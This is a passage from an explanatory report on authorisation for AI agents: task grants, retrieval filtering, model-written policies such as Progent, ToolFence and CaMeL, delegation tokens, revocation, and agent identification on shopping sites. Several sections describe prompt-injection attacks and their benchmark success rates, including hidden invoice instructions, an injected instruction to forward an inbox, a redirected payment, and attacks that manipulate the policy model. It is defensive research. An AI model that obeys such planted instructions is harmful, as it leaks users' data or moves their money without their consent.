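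Dana's firm should therefore run checks in at least two of these locations. The gateway could check the task grant, while the invoice service checks Dana's rights and accepts connections only from the gateway. That would close the direct route, but the agent could still get an invoice attached to an old email, so the mail system needs its own check.

A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network connections, doesn't replace these checks. It can stop the assistant from deleting files on the server. But if the sandbox permits email, a misled assistant can still send sensitive data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

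### Five calls for one task

The firm's rules let the assistant draft emails but not send them. Suppose the firm now adds one exception that lets the assistant send a message after its principal has approved the exact text and recipient. Here are five calls the assistant might make.

| Call | Dana's rights | Assistant's ceiling | Task grant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 20417 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
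| Search all Norvik invoices for 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse, but Dana may extend the grant |
| Read invoice 31000, from another supplier | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Create a draft to accounts@norvik.example | Yes | Yes | Yes, once | Allow |
| Send the draft | Yes | With approval | No | Ask Dana to approve this message |

The first call passes because all three sets contain "read invoice 20417".

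The search fails because the grant lists 12 invoice numbers and the search would return others. Dana could read those invoices herself, so the server can show her a prompt with the option to add them to the grant. The enforcement point could instead return only the invoices in the grant, but it would then have to mark the results as incomplete. Otherwise, the assistant might tell Norvik that the firm received only 12 invoices in 2025.

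Invoice 31000 is among the 20,000 that Dana can't read. Asking her to approve the call would be pointless, since she can't delegate access she doesn't have. If she could read the invoice, the call would still fail because the grant doesn't include that invoice, and the firm would have to decide whether to ask her to approve a request so far from the task.

The fourth call passes because the recipient matches and the assistant hasn't yet created a draft. The enforcement point then marks that permission as used. This rule depends on the mail tool working as described. If an update makes "create draft" send messages automatically after ten minutes, the same permission also lets the assistant send email. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying permissions to a specific tool version and reviewing them when the tool changes.

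Sending is a separate action, and Dana can't judge the message until the assistant has written it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a task grant from an approval, in which a person confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Dana's approval screen should show the recipient and the full text. The server can then store a hash of both, and the enforcement point can refuse the call if the assistant changes either afterwards.

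The permission must still carry those limits when it reaches the mail system. In an example by Zhou and Zhang, a policy correctly allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns that permission into a credential that specifies only "send mail". The mail service can find that credential valid and still deliver the summary to Bob. For Dana, either the token must carry the recipient and the hash, or the gateway must check them before it forwards the message.

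If the mail service times out, the firm should assume Dana's approval may already have been used. Revoking the assistant's access would block another attempt, but the gateway would still have to query the mail service to find out whether Norvik has already received the message.

### Filtering data before the model reads it

Many assistants find material through a search index. A program copies the firm's documents into the index, searches it for passages related to a question, and adds the best matches to the model's context, the text it works from. To copy the documents, the program usually needs access to all of them. If searches run with the same access, Dana's question about late payments could bring up invoices she isn't allowed to read.

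The search program should therefore apply Dana's rights and the task grant before it returns anything. Ibrahim and Li would let an employee's assistant inherit the employee's document rights. The search program should look up those rights for each search. If it copies them into the index once a month, Dana's assistant may keep finding her old team's documents for weeks after she changes teams.

Filtering before choosing the best matches also gives better results. Suppose the program picks the 12 best matches from all 60,000 invoices and then removes those Dana can't read. She can't read a third of the collection, so if the same share of the matches is removed, about eight remain. Filtering first would give her the 12 best matches among the invoices she can read.

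A filter on the assistant's final answer would be too late, because by then the model may have put a confidential figure into a web search or an email draft, or saved it to memory for another conversation. It may also have reworded the information, so that a filter looking for an account number misses "the account ending in 4471". If a document it read contained hidden instructions, the assistant may already have acted on them. Revoking access then stops future reads but, as Zhou and Zhang note, can't recall information that someone has received.

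The same approach works for parts of a document. To explain why an invoice is unpaid, the assistant needs its status, dates, amount and the reason for any hold. It doesn't need Norvik's bank details, so the invoice service can leave that field out. A hidden instruction to collect bank details would then fail, unless the details also appear in a scanned copy of the invoice.

Text that passes the filter on Dana's rights can still be unsafe. Norvik writes the invoices she is allowed to read, and anyone who broke into Norvik's systems could write them too. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which a few crafted texts in a large collection reliably steered a model's answers. The enforcement point therefore still has to check the calls the agent makes after reading the text.

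### Policies written by a model

Someone has to turn each request into rules, and since the firm can't employ a security engineer to do this for every task, several systems use a language model. Surapani and colleagues object that this can be circular, since a manipulated model could write the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The designs differ mainly in what they let the policy-writing model read.

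Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) generates a policy from context designated as trusted. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) specifies the policy in more detail. It gives a separate model only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. The model writes a policy that covers the permitted tools and their effects, where each argument must come from, the order of the steps and how often each may happen. An ordinary program then checks every call against that policy.

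The origin of a tool call's arguments matters when an attack uses a permitted tool. In an example by Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. A message from elsewhere contains an instruction to pay the same amount to a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so a check on those alone would let the payment through. ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill.

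Progent lets its policy change as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says:

1. The first policy permits only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes access to the mailbox and Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack permission to that recipient.
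4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The policy doesn't permit sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The message in step 4 could also persuade the model to add permission for sending email. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. For Dana's task, the solver could look for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If the model removes a paid invoice from the list of 12, no such call exists, so the change takes effect automatically. Replacing the list with "invoices 20400 to 20700" would allow invoice 20419, so that change needs approval.

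In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. Requiring approval prevents this only if the person or program giving it can recognise a bad update.

CaMeL avoids most updates by planning tool calls in advance. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program that makes those calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the facts the program needs. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can apply rules to every call. Text in an invoice may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch.

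### Results on simulated attacks

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. Researchers plant instructions in the material the agent reads, then measure how often the agent follows them and how often it completes the user's task. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten other kinds of agent.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and tested CaMeL on five models. The table shows the results for CaMeL running separately in each agent.

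| System and test | Successful attacks without it | With it | Effect on legitimate tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change | Extra model calls, and approval for 6% of updates |
| Progent, ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change | Extra model calls |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 percentage points fewer completed | 1.63× overhead |
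| CaMeL, adapted AgentDojo, five-model average | 12.9% | 0.2% | Substantial loss, smaller for the strongest models | 12.95× overhead in Li and colleagues' separate comparison |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and test conditions differ. In the CaMeL test, the share of attacks that models carried out without any defence ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also completed 86.6% of the legitimate tasks without CaMeL.

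Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5's result does not show that good models can do without outside controls, because the benchmark may lack the attacks that would work. In large-scale tests they cite, attackers who adapted to their targets had some success against every leading model. Even with no successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate for these particular attacks could be as high as 0.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

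The figures in the table come from the benchmarks' own attacks, which weren't adapted to the defence. Shi and colleagues separately tested three attacks designed to defeat Progent. One told the policy-writing model to allow all tools, another asked it to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used an automated system to search for effective wording. Progent approved every policy update in these tests, to imitate a careless user, and the attacks still raised the success rate "only marginally". This is encouraging, but three attacks can't show how well Progent would resist attackers with months to experiment.

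The main Progent results also used automatic approval. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore depends on the policy-writing model resisting manipulation, not on the guarantee that access can grow only with someone's consent. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to 0%. But Shi and colleagues assumed that reviewers had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious recipient. A busy office worker might approve one.

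They also left out two travel attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They considered these unrealistic, because an attacker who controls the source of the hotel information could change it, and even a person couldn't tell. That is reasonable for testing permissions, though a traveller who ends up in the wrong hotel would still count it as a failure. On ASB, most successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate ones.

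Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any permission rules, so they measured only the benefit of planning before reading untrusted text. Rules on individual values, such as who may receive an email, could stop more attacks but might also block more legitimate work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task completion on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In their newer test, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL completed substantially fewer tasks, mostly because agents discovered halfway through that they needed a step missing from the plan.

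All these tests count attacks that happened. Zhou and Zhang argue that researchers should also measure the unauthorised actions that remain possible. A policy that let Dana's assistant read all 40,000 invoices would get a perfect score if no attack in the test tried to read more than twelve.

The delay depends heavily on the design. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full policy decision may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds each, Dana's 13 permitted calls would take 2.6 seconds longer. Some systems also call a second model, which takes longer. If the overhead figures for ToolFence and CaMeL are multiples of the normal running time, a 20-second task would take about 33 seconds with ToolFence and more than four minutes with CaMeL. Li and colleagues developed ToolFence and measured only a subset of tasks, so an independent comparison would be useful.

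### Refusing needed calls or allowing harmful ones

A stricter policy blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work, because the same source may give an agent both real and false reasons to access data. An email from Norvik could lead the assistant to a credit note it needs, or hidden text in the same email could send it to the payroll file.

An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside material, because some tasks require following one. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a one-time code and tells the user to enter it on the next page. An agent that has to log in must follow that instruction. ToolFence sends such unplanned steps to a separate model, which can add a narrow permission to the policy. This lets the agent finish some tasks that would otherwise fail, but the hardest cases then depend on a model's judgement.

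Shi and colleagues compared several settings for Progent. Keeping the first policy fixed stopped many attacks, because users often state their goal clearly. Automatically accepting all updates let the agent complete more tasks and reduced successful attacks, since the updates narrowed permissions as well as widening them. Accepting only updates that narrowed permissions gave the best security without human review.

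The right setting depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose ToolFence's AgentDojo figures applied to Dana's 20 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 involved an attack. Without the control, an attack would succeed about once every 236 working days. With it, about 94 legitimate tasks would fail over the same period. If Dana lost ten minutes to each failure, preventing one successful attack would take roughly 16 hours of her time.

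That trade-off is worthwhile if the attack would redirect a £5,000 payment, but not if it would only add an odd sentence to a draft that Dana will read anyway. The firm can therefore allow drafts and internal reads more freely, and apply strict checks to anything that sends data out or moves money. An assistant that reads an unnecessary purchase order does little harm as long as it can't send the contents to anyone.

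## What happens when one agent passes work to another?

Four of the 12 Norvik invoices are in dispute. The firm's ledger shows a payment for each of them, but Norvik denies receiving the money, so the invoice system still lists them as unpaid. Dana's assistant can't read the ledger, so it asks the firm's ledger agent about the four invoices. The ledger agent then asks an agent at the firm's bank for the status of four payment reference numbers. Three agents are now working for Dana, who has dealt with only one of them.

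Dana's task grant let the assistant read 12 invoices and create one draft, but not pass anything on. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. The firm's server therefore prompts Dana to extend the grant, and at 09:18 she lets the assistant ask the ledger agent, and through it the bank, what happened to 4 payments.

| Request | What the caller must prove | What it may get |
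|---|---|---|
| Assistant to invoice service | It is the firm's assistant, working for Dana on task T-4821 | 12 invoices |
| Assistant to ledger agent | The same, and that Dana allowed it to pass on this part of the task | Payment records for 4 invoices |
| Ledger agent to bank service | It is the firm's ledger agent, and the firm stands behind a request that belongs to an approved task | The status of 4 payments |

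The ledger agent can normally look up every payment the firm has made. If it used that access to answer the assistant, Dana's limits would stop applying at the first handover. So it has to work out the overlap again, this time between Dana's rights, its own ceiling and the extended grant.

The ledger agent's request to the bank needs its own permission, because permission to read an invoice doesn't include permission to query a bank. Dana's extension therefore has to include both. The ledger agent also has to translate the 4 invoice numbers into 4 payment references. If it gets one wrong, it asks the bank about another supplier's payment, even though the list still has only 4 entries.

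### The history inside a token

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues can record a chain of agents. Its `act` field names the current actor, and a second `act` field inside the first names the actor before it. Without the scope and expiry fields, the ledger agent's token for the bank might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://status.bank.example",
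  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/ledger-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/invoice-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The ledger agent is acting for Dana, and the invoice assistant acted before it. If another agent took over, its name would go at the outermost level, and the other two agents' names would each move one level deeper.

The bank service may log this history, but the standard requires it to base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the firm discovers at 09:20 that someone has tampered with the assistant, and suspends it. If the bank service receives this token a minute later, it may not refuse it on the grounds that the token names the suspended assistant.

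A rule that requires proof of the whole chain therefore can't rely on the last service to check it. Instead, the firm can check each handover as it happens. When the ledger agent asks the firm's server for a bank token, it submits the token it got from the assistant, which still lists the assistant as the current actor. The server can refuse the request at that point. It can also use an optional field called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to become the actor. If the assistant's token names the ledger agent in that field but the marketing bot submits it, the server can refuse the bot's request.

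The bank still has to trust the firm's account of all this. The standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step, so the issuing server's single signature covers the whole history, including any errors in it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for preserving and validating the path. Some disclose the full path to the receiving service, and others disclose part of it or only the actor. The proposal is a draft, and services that follow the current standard won't apply it.

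### A new token for every handover

With a central server, the chain works like this:

1. The assistant gets a token for the ledger agent that covers 4 invoices.
2. The ledger agent looks up the payments and sends the token to the firm's server, along with its own credential and the 4 references.
3. The server checks that Dana's task is still open, that her extension includes the bank, and that the references belong to those invoices.
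4. It issues a token for the bank service that covers 4 payment statuses.

The server can make each token narrower than the one before, but it doesn't have to. Jones and colleagues only suggest scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse. A badly configured server could accept a token for 4 invoices and return a validly signed one for the firm's entire payment history.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

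Macaroons, which date from 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a piece of text. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The firm's server starts with a secret key *K*, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "task T-4821, payment records")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only invoices 20431, 20460, 20519, 20571")
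s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires 09:30")
```

The server gives the assistant the first line of text and `s0`. The assistant adds the invoice numbers and the expiry time, then passes on all three lines of text but only the code `s2`. The ledger agent can add a fourth restriction by using `s2` as a key. It can't remove the expiry time, because it would need `s1` to produce a matching code. A service that has *K* recalculates the codes from the beginning, then checks that the request meets every restriction.

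This prevents later holders from expanding the token, but the issuer can still make it too broad initially. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with scopes chosen by how well their meaning matches the task. If that match is poor, every later token can inherit the unnecessary access. The assistant can also fail to add a restriction.

Macaroons suit the firm's own ledger better than the bank. To check one, the bank would need *K*, and with *K* it could create tokens of its own. Successors such as Biscuit use public-key signatures instead, so the bank could check a token without being able to issue one. But the bank doesn't know what invoice 20431 is, and it should refuse any token with a restriction it can't evaluate, so the ledger agent needs a different token for the bank anyway.

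A basic macaroon also works for anyone who holds it, and the codes don't show who added each restriction. The firm would have to add proof of who the agent and the principal are to satisfy the rule.

### One token that carries the original request

A request to the ledger may pass through several programs before one of them finds the payment. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that all of them work from the same signed facts. The entry point to the system exchanges an ordinary access token for a transaction token, which the programs pass along unchanged. This token holds the user's identity, details of the original call and the authorisation context, and lasts for minutes at most.

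Their draft calls the transaction's intent or purpose a key aspect of that context and recommends defining it as narrowly as possible. The firm could include task T-4821 in the context so that even the last program in the ledger system could check which task a lookup belongs to. If a compromised program expanded the list from 4 invoice numbers to 400, the signature would no longer match.

However, every program receives the same token, so authority doesn't shrink as the work is passed on. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes that the token service replace the token whenever a new agent takes over. The new token still identifies the user and the original agent, with an updated handover count and the current agent's name.

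Raut's draft puts the original agent in `act` and the current one in a separate field, but under the exchange standard, `act` names the current actor. A service that read Raut's token by the exchange standard's rules could check the assistant's permissions when the ledger agent was calling. Raut's proposal is an individual draft. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on the basic transaction token and plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

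| | New token for each handover | Macaroons | Transaction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can widen authority by mistake | The server, at any exchange | The issuer, when it creates the first token | The token service, when it issues or replaces a token |
| What works offline | Checking a token with a saved public key | Narrowing and checking | Checking a token and handing it along within one system |
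| What the last service receives about Dana | Her identity and the earlier agents, unless the server uses a pseudonym | Only what the issuer and holders wrote into the token, possibly nothing | Her identity and details of her request, which can include her IP address |

The central server fits Dana's chain best. It can translate invoices into payment references and confirm that her task is still open, and the bank doesn't need her name. The drawback is that the server must be running whenever one agent passes work to another. A transaction token would still be useful inside the ledger system, where the permission stays the same from one program to the next.

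### Dana cancels at 09:25

Norvik phones to say the money has arrived. Dana cancels the task, but the ledger agent already has a token for the bank and is requesting an update every ten seconds.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple formula for how much an agent can still do after a cancellation:

**late operations = *v* × (token lifetime + delay)**

Here *v* is the number of operations per minute, and the delay is the time the cancellation takes to reach the firm's server. If the delay is 30 seconds, in the worst case the server issues a new token just before the cancellation arrives. At six operations a minute, a 5-minute token then allows 6 × 5.5 = 33 operations after the cancellation is sent, and an 8-hour token allows 6 × 480.5 = 2,883.

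The exposure grows if the expiry clock restarts at every handover. A server that checks only whether the incoming token has expired, and not whether the task is still open, would let each of three agents exchange a token in its last second for one with a full lifetime.

| Token lifetime | One token | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes, 33 requests | 15.5 minutes, 93 requests |
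| 8 hours | 8 hours and 30 seconds, 2,883 requests | 24 hours and 30 seconds, 8,643 requests |

Tulshibagwale and colleagues let a transaction token outlive the token it is based on if the token service's policy allows it. For chains of agents, the firm should instead ensure that no new token expires later than the original, and check the task before each exchange. Five-minute tokens also add overhead, since an agent that works for eight hours needs 96 of them.

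Expiry limits how long the ledger agent can continue, and the grant limits what it can reach. With a narrow token, 2,883 late requests reveal only the same 4 payment statuses, but with a token for the firm's whole history, they could reveal 2,883 different payments.

Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. Their relationship-based checks follow a live graph, so deleting the link from Dana to her assistant would take effect at the next request. This works well within the firm, but the bank would have to query the firm's graph for each request or accept a copy that may be out of date.

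### Has the work really stopped?

Some of the work may continue even when every token is no longer valid. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the original token and confirms that the local program has exited. Before it shut down, the program had put a message in another service's queue and made a reservation there. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. This would matter much more to Dana if the remaining work were a payment than if it were a status check.

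Asking each service whether it has finished isn't enough either. The ledger system could report an empty outgoing queue and then send a message, and the bank could report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports would be true, but a request would still be on its way.

Zhu and Wang's protocol first retires the cancelled authority, so nobody can issue more under it. Each service then sets a "fence", a point after which it rejects anything that relies on the cancelled authority. The services also account for everything they accepted before the fence and for every message between them. Only then can the coordinator report that the cancelled authority can have no further effect. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the coordinator waits.

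In the tests, two runs that relied on cancellation alone and one that retired the authority without a fence accepted a late action. Two runs that retired the authority and used a fence rejected it. All 17 test cases produced the expected result, but the tests involved no outside providers. To use the protocol with a real bank, the firm would need the bank to build the fence and report on it.

### When two people need the same agent

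Suppose Omar has his own agent preparing a report on late payments, and it uses the same ledger agent:

```
Dana -> invoice assistant --+
                            +--> ledger agent -> bank service
Omar -> report agent -------+
```

If the firm cancelled everything below Dana, it would also stop Omar's report. If it cancelled only the agents on its own systems, it might miss the bank service, which could keep working without any remaining authority. Liu and colleagues calculate who should lose access when somebody withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*:

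**T(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)**

"Reach" means the set of parties whose authority traces back to an original source, here Dana or Omar. The backslash means "remove the second set's members from the first". When Dana withdraws her delegation, only the invoice assistant loses its last route to a source, because the ledger agent and the bank service still have one through Omar.

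If Omar cancels at the same moment, the firm has to delete both links before it recalculates. If it calculates the two withdrawals separately and combines the results, it removes only the report agent and the invoice assistant. The ledger agent and the bank service keep running, although neither has a source any more. Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases in random graphs.

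They also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source, VERA kept the agent running, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn link stopped it. They chose those cases because the agent had a second source, so the result mostly confirms that the software follows the formula. The workflows were controlled examples, and the tests didn't measure how quickly a cancellation reaches other organisations.

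The formula determines only whether the ledger agent keeps any authority. The rule needs more detail than that, because Omar's delegation shouldn't let the agent finish Dana's 4 requests. Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which source of authority each piece of work relies on. If that source is cancelled, the work can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another source that is sufficient by itself. If Omar's report covers one of the same payments, the ledger agent may check that payment for him, and the log records his name.

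Their record also handles joint approval, which VERA's formula doesn't. It lists the smallest groups of people whose authority is enough for an action. The groups for a status check might be {Dana} and {Omar}, while the only group for a payment that needs both clerks is {Dana, Omar}. When Dana cancels, the system crosses out every group that includes her, so the payment stops even if Omar still wants it.

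### When the bank has its own issuer

The bank can verify the firm's signature only if it already has the firm's public key and has decided which of the firm's claims to accept. The bank has no record of Dana's passkey tap or her approval at 09:18. It can still limit the damage from a false statement by accepting the firm's tokens only for the firm's own accounts. An attacker who took over the firm's server could then invent employees and approvals, but couldn't read another customer's payments.

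The firm also has to trust the bank's keys. If somebody forged a reply that all 4 payments had failed, an accounts clerk might pay Norvik twice.

The bank doesn't need to know who Dana is. Jones and colleagues allow a token to identify the user by a pseudonym, and the firm could use a new one for each task so that the bank can't follow one clerk's work over time. If something went wrong, the bank would give the firm the pseudonym and the firm would look up the person. The firm should also leave "dana" out of the other fields, since an agent called `danas-assistant` would reveal her name.

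These arrangements become hard to manage as the number of companies grows. Ten companies that all deal with one another directly have 45 pairs of issuers to connect, and each pair must also agree on what the fields mean. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or for issuers and services to signal that they support it.

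VERA avoids a central check at each decision, but the participants still need to get one another's keys in advance. They also need a list of every agent with authority, signed by somebody all the companies trust, so that nobody can quietly omit an agent from a proof. In tests, the proofs were about two thirds the size of the full signed record, so the bank might learn a good deal about how the firm organises its agents.

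### What Provable Authority adds

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose a shared issuer instead. All of them are executives at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. Under their protocol, a bank or marketplace would trust a limited set of ChainIT keys rather than keep a key for every agent. They acknowledge that an attacker who compromised ChainIT's issuing systems could affect everyone who relies on them.

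The protocol keeps a permanent record of what an organisation delegated and tracks separately whether the delegation is still valid. A service must check the current status or use a signed copy of it recent enough for the risk involved. High-risk payments require a live check. The agent also needs a single-use credential, which a hash ties to one exact transaction, much as a hash can tie Dana's approval to the text of an email.

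Blackburn and colleagues also address overspending across several tokens, which narrowing each token can't prevent. Suppose an agent with $5,000 left in its monthly budget gives two other agents a token for $4,000 each. Each token is narrower than the agent's own authority, but together they allow $8,000. In the ChainIT design, a central ledger reserves the money before issuing the payment credential. If two $4,000 proposals arrive at once with $5,000 left, only one gets a reservation.

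That scenario is only an illustration. The paper specifies the protocol and works through fictional payments at a company called Acme, but it reports no measurements, attacks or trials with a bank. Existing payment networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so each would need an adapter to enforce them. In the Acme example, the agent may not pass on its authority. The records have a field for redelegation rules, but the paper gives no example of a chain like the one from Dana's assistant to the ledger agent and the bank.

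## How could the rule work between websites and agents that do not know each other?

Dana's firm and its bank already had a contract and each other's keys, so the bank could decide in advance which of the firm's statements to accept. A shop on the open web usually has neither. Suppose Dana, at home, asks an agent on her phone to buy a desk lamp. A consumer company runs this agent for her and thousands of other people. The shop has never dealt with that company, and Dana's employer has nothing to do with the purchase.

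Requests from all these people reach the shop from the company's servers and look alike. Websites used to build trust in a customer by recognising the same device, browser and internet address, but an agent service substitutes its own. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* gives an example from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. In it, a personal assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. If one disputes a purchase, the store can't prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If one has been guessing passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

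The numbers are much larger for a popular agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, by October 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. If one in 10,000 of them abused a shop, blocking Muse to stop those 1,000 people would also turn away the other 9,999,000.

### Amazon blocks Muse

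Amazon blocked Muse after Meta declined its request to leave Amazon's store out of the agent. On 20 September 2026, people who sent Muse to the store began to get a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes Amazon's spokesperson as saying that apps that buy from other businesses for their users should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

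Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. Both accounts can be true, since software can fill in a stored password without the AI model reading it. This makes the password safer, but the agent is still impersonating the customer because the shop can't tell its login from the customer's own.

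Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop, centred on the same issue. Perplexity had decided not to send the identifying text, which Amazon could have used to block the assistant. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

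In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) concluded for the court that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. Perplexity's assistant, Comet, runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Smith therefore reasoned that the user "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Smith also noted that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping. The ruling covers only these facts, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

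On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, a judge trimmed the complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

Better proof would not end Amazon's dispute with Meta, because much of it is about money. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) names advertising and search as the key issues in the companies' talks. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its revenue, according to UA.News. Agents could threaten that income by taking shoppers past the adverts. Even if Muse identified itself perfectly, Amazon could still refuse it, and identification would make refusing easier. Agent companies therefore have little reason to identify their agents unless shops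 offer access in return.

### What an agent could show the shop

Four kinds of proof are on offer.

| Design | What it proves | Who issues the proof | What the shop checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests (Web Bot Auth) | Which company operates the agent | The operator | The signature, against the operator's public key | In use |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | That requests come from one session, account or person | The operator or a third party | The identifier and its record at the shop | Proposed in November 2026 |
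| x401 | A fact about the person, such as age | Any issuer the shop accepts | The issuer, the fact and that the proof answers this request | Draft specification; in production, according to its developer |
| Payment mandate | That a person approved certain purchase terms | The person, using a wallet | The person's signature, against the terms | Published specifications; at least one vendor says its wallet signs them |

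Web Bot Auth is the simplest option. An agent's operator signs the agent's requests and publishes its public key, so even a website that has never dealt with the operator can verify which company sent them. The website can't verify this from identifying text alone.

A Web Bot Auth signature from Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI applications, shows that a request came from Browserbase's systems. The company claims too much when it says Web Bot Auth will let it assert the "good intentions" of its customers' agents, because the signature would be equally valid on a request to test stolen card numbers. The signature also doesn't distinguish between users, so Dana's request and a thief's would both carry Browserbase's signature.

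### Telling one user from another

Trusted Agent Delegation is meant to separate them. Cloudflare published it on 5 November 2026 with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a credential intended to show that its holder is a real person. A site would choose among four levels of identification according to risk:

- **Nothing.** The shop can judge only the agent.
- **Session.** Requests from one running copy of the agent share an identifier, so the shop can stop that copy.
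- **Account.** The operator or a third party supplies a stable identifier that links a user's visits.
- **Unique.** A third party supplies an identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or a World ID.

The shop might let Dana's agent browse lamps without giving an identifier, then ask for an account identifier at the checkout. If another user tried stolen cards, the shop could block that user's account and report it to the operator, much as email providers receive reports of spam. The operator would have to act on the report, and Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators do this before it gives them "verified" status.

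The levels differ mainly in how easily a blocked person can return. An abuser who loses a session can start another. Opening a new account takes more effort, and getting a second government ID is harder still. But the levels that make it harder for an abuser to return also make it harder for Dana to shop without a record.

The system is not finished. The working group is still forming, and Biometric Update reports no timelines. Cloudflare has a related tool in early access that lets a site block one account by a scrambled user ID without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Tools for Humanity and Cloudflare both stand to gain, since Tools for Humanity supplies one of the credentials for the top level and Cloudflare would decide which operators count as verified.

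An account identifier tells the shop that the same customer has returned. It doesn't show whether she asked for a lamp.

### Asking for one fact about Dana

Suppose Dana adds a kitchen knife to her order. In England and Wales the shop may not sell it to anyone under 18, so it needs to know that she is old enough but not her name. The x401 protocol, which the identity company Proof launched in June 2026, gives websites a standard way to ask. Under the draft by Buchner and Agarwal, in *x401*, the purchase would go like this:

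1. The agent tries to check out.
2. The shop replies with a header called `PROOF-REQUEST`, which asks for proof that the buyer is over 18 and specifies which issuers the shop trusts.
3. The agent passes the request, unchanged, to Dana's wallet, the software that holds her credentials.
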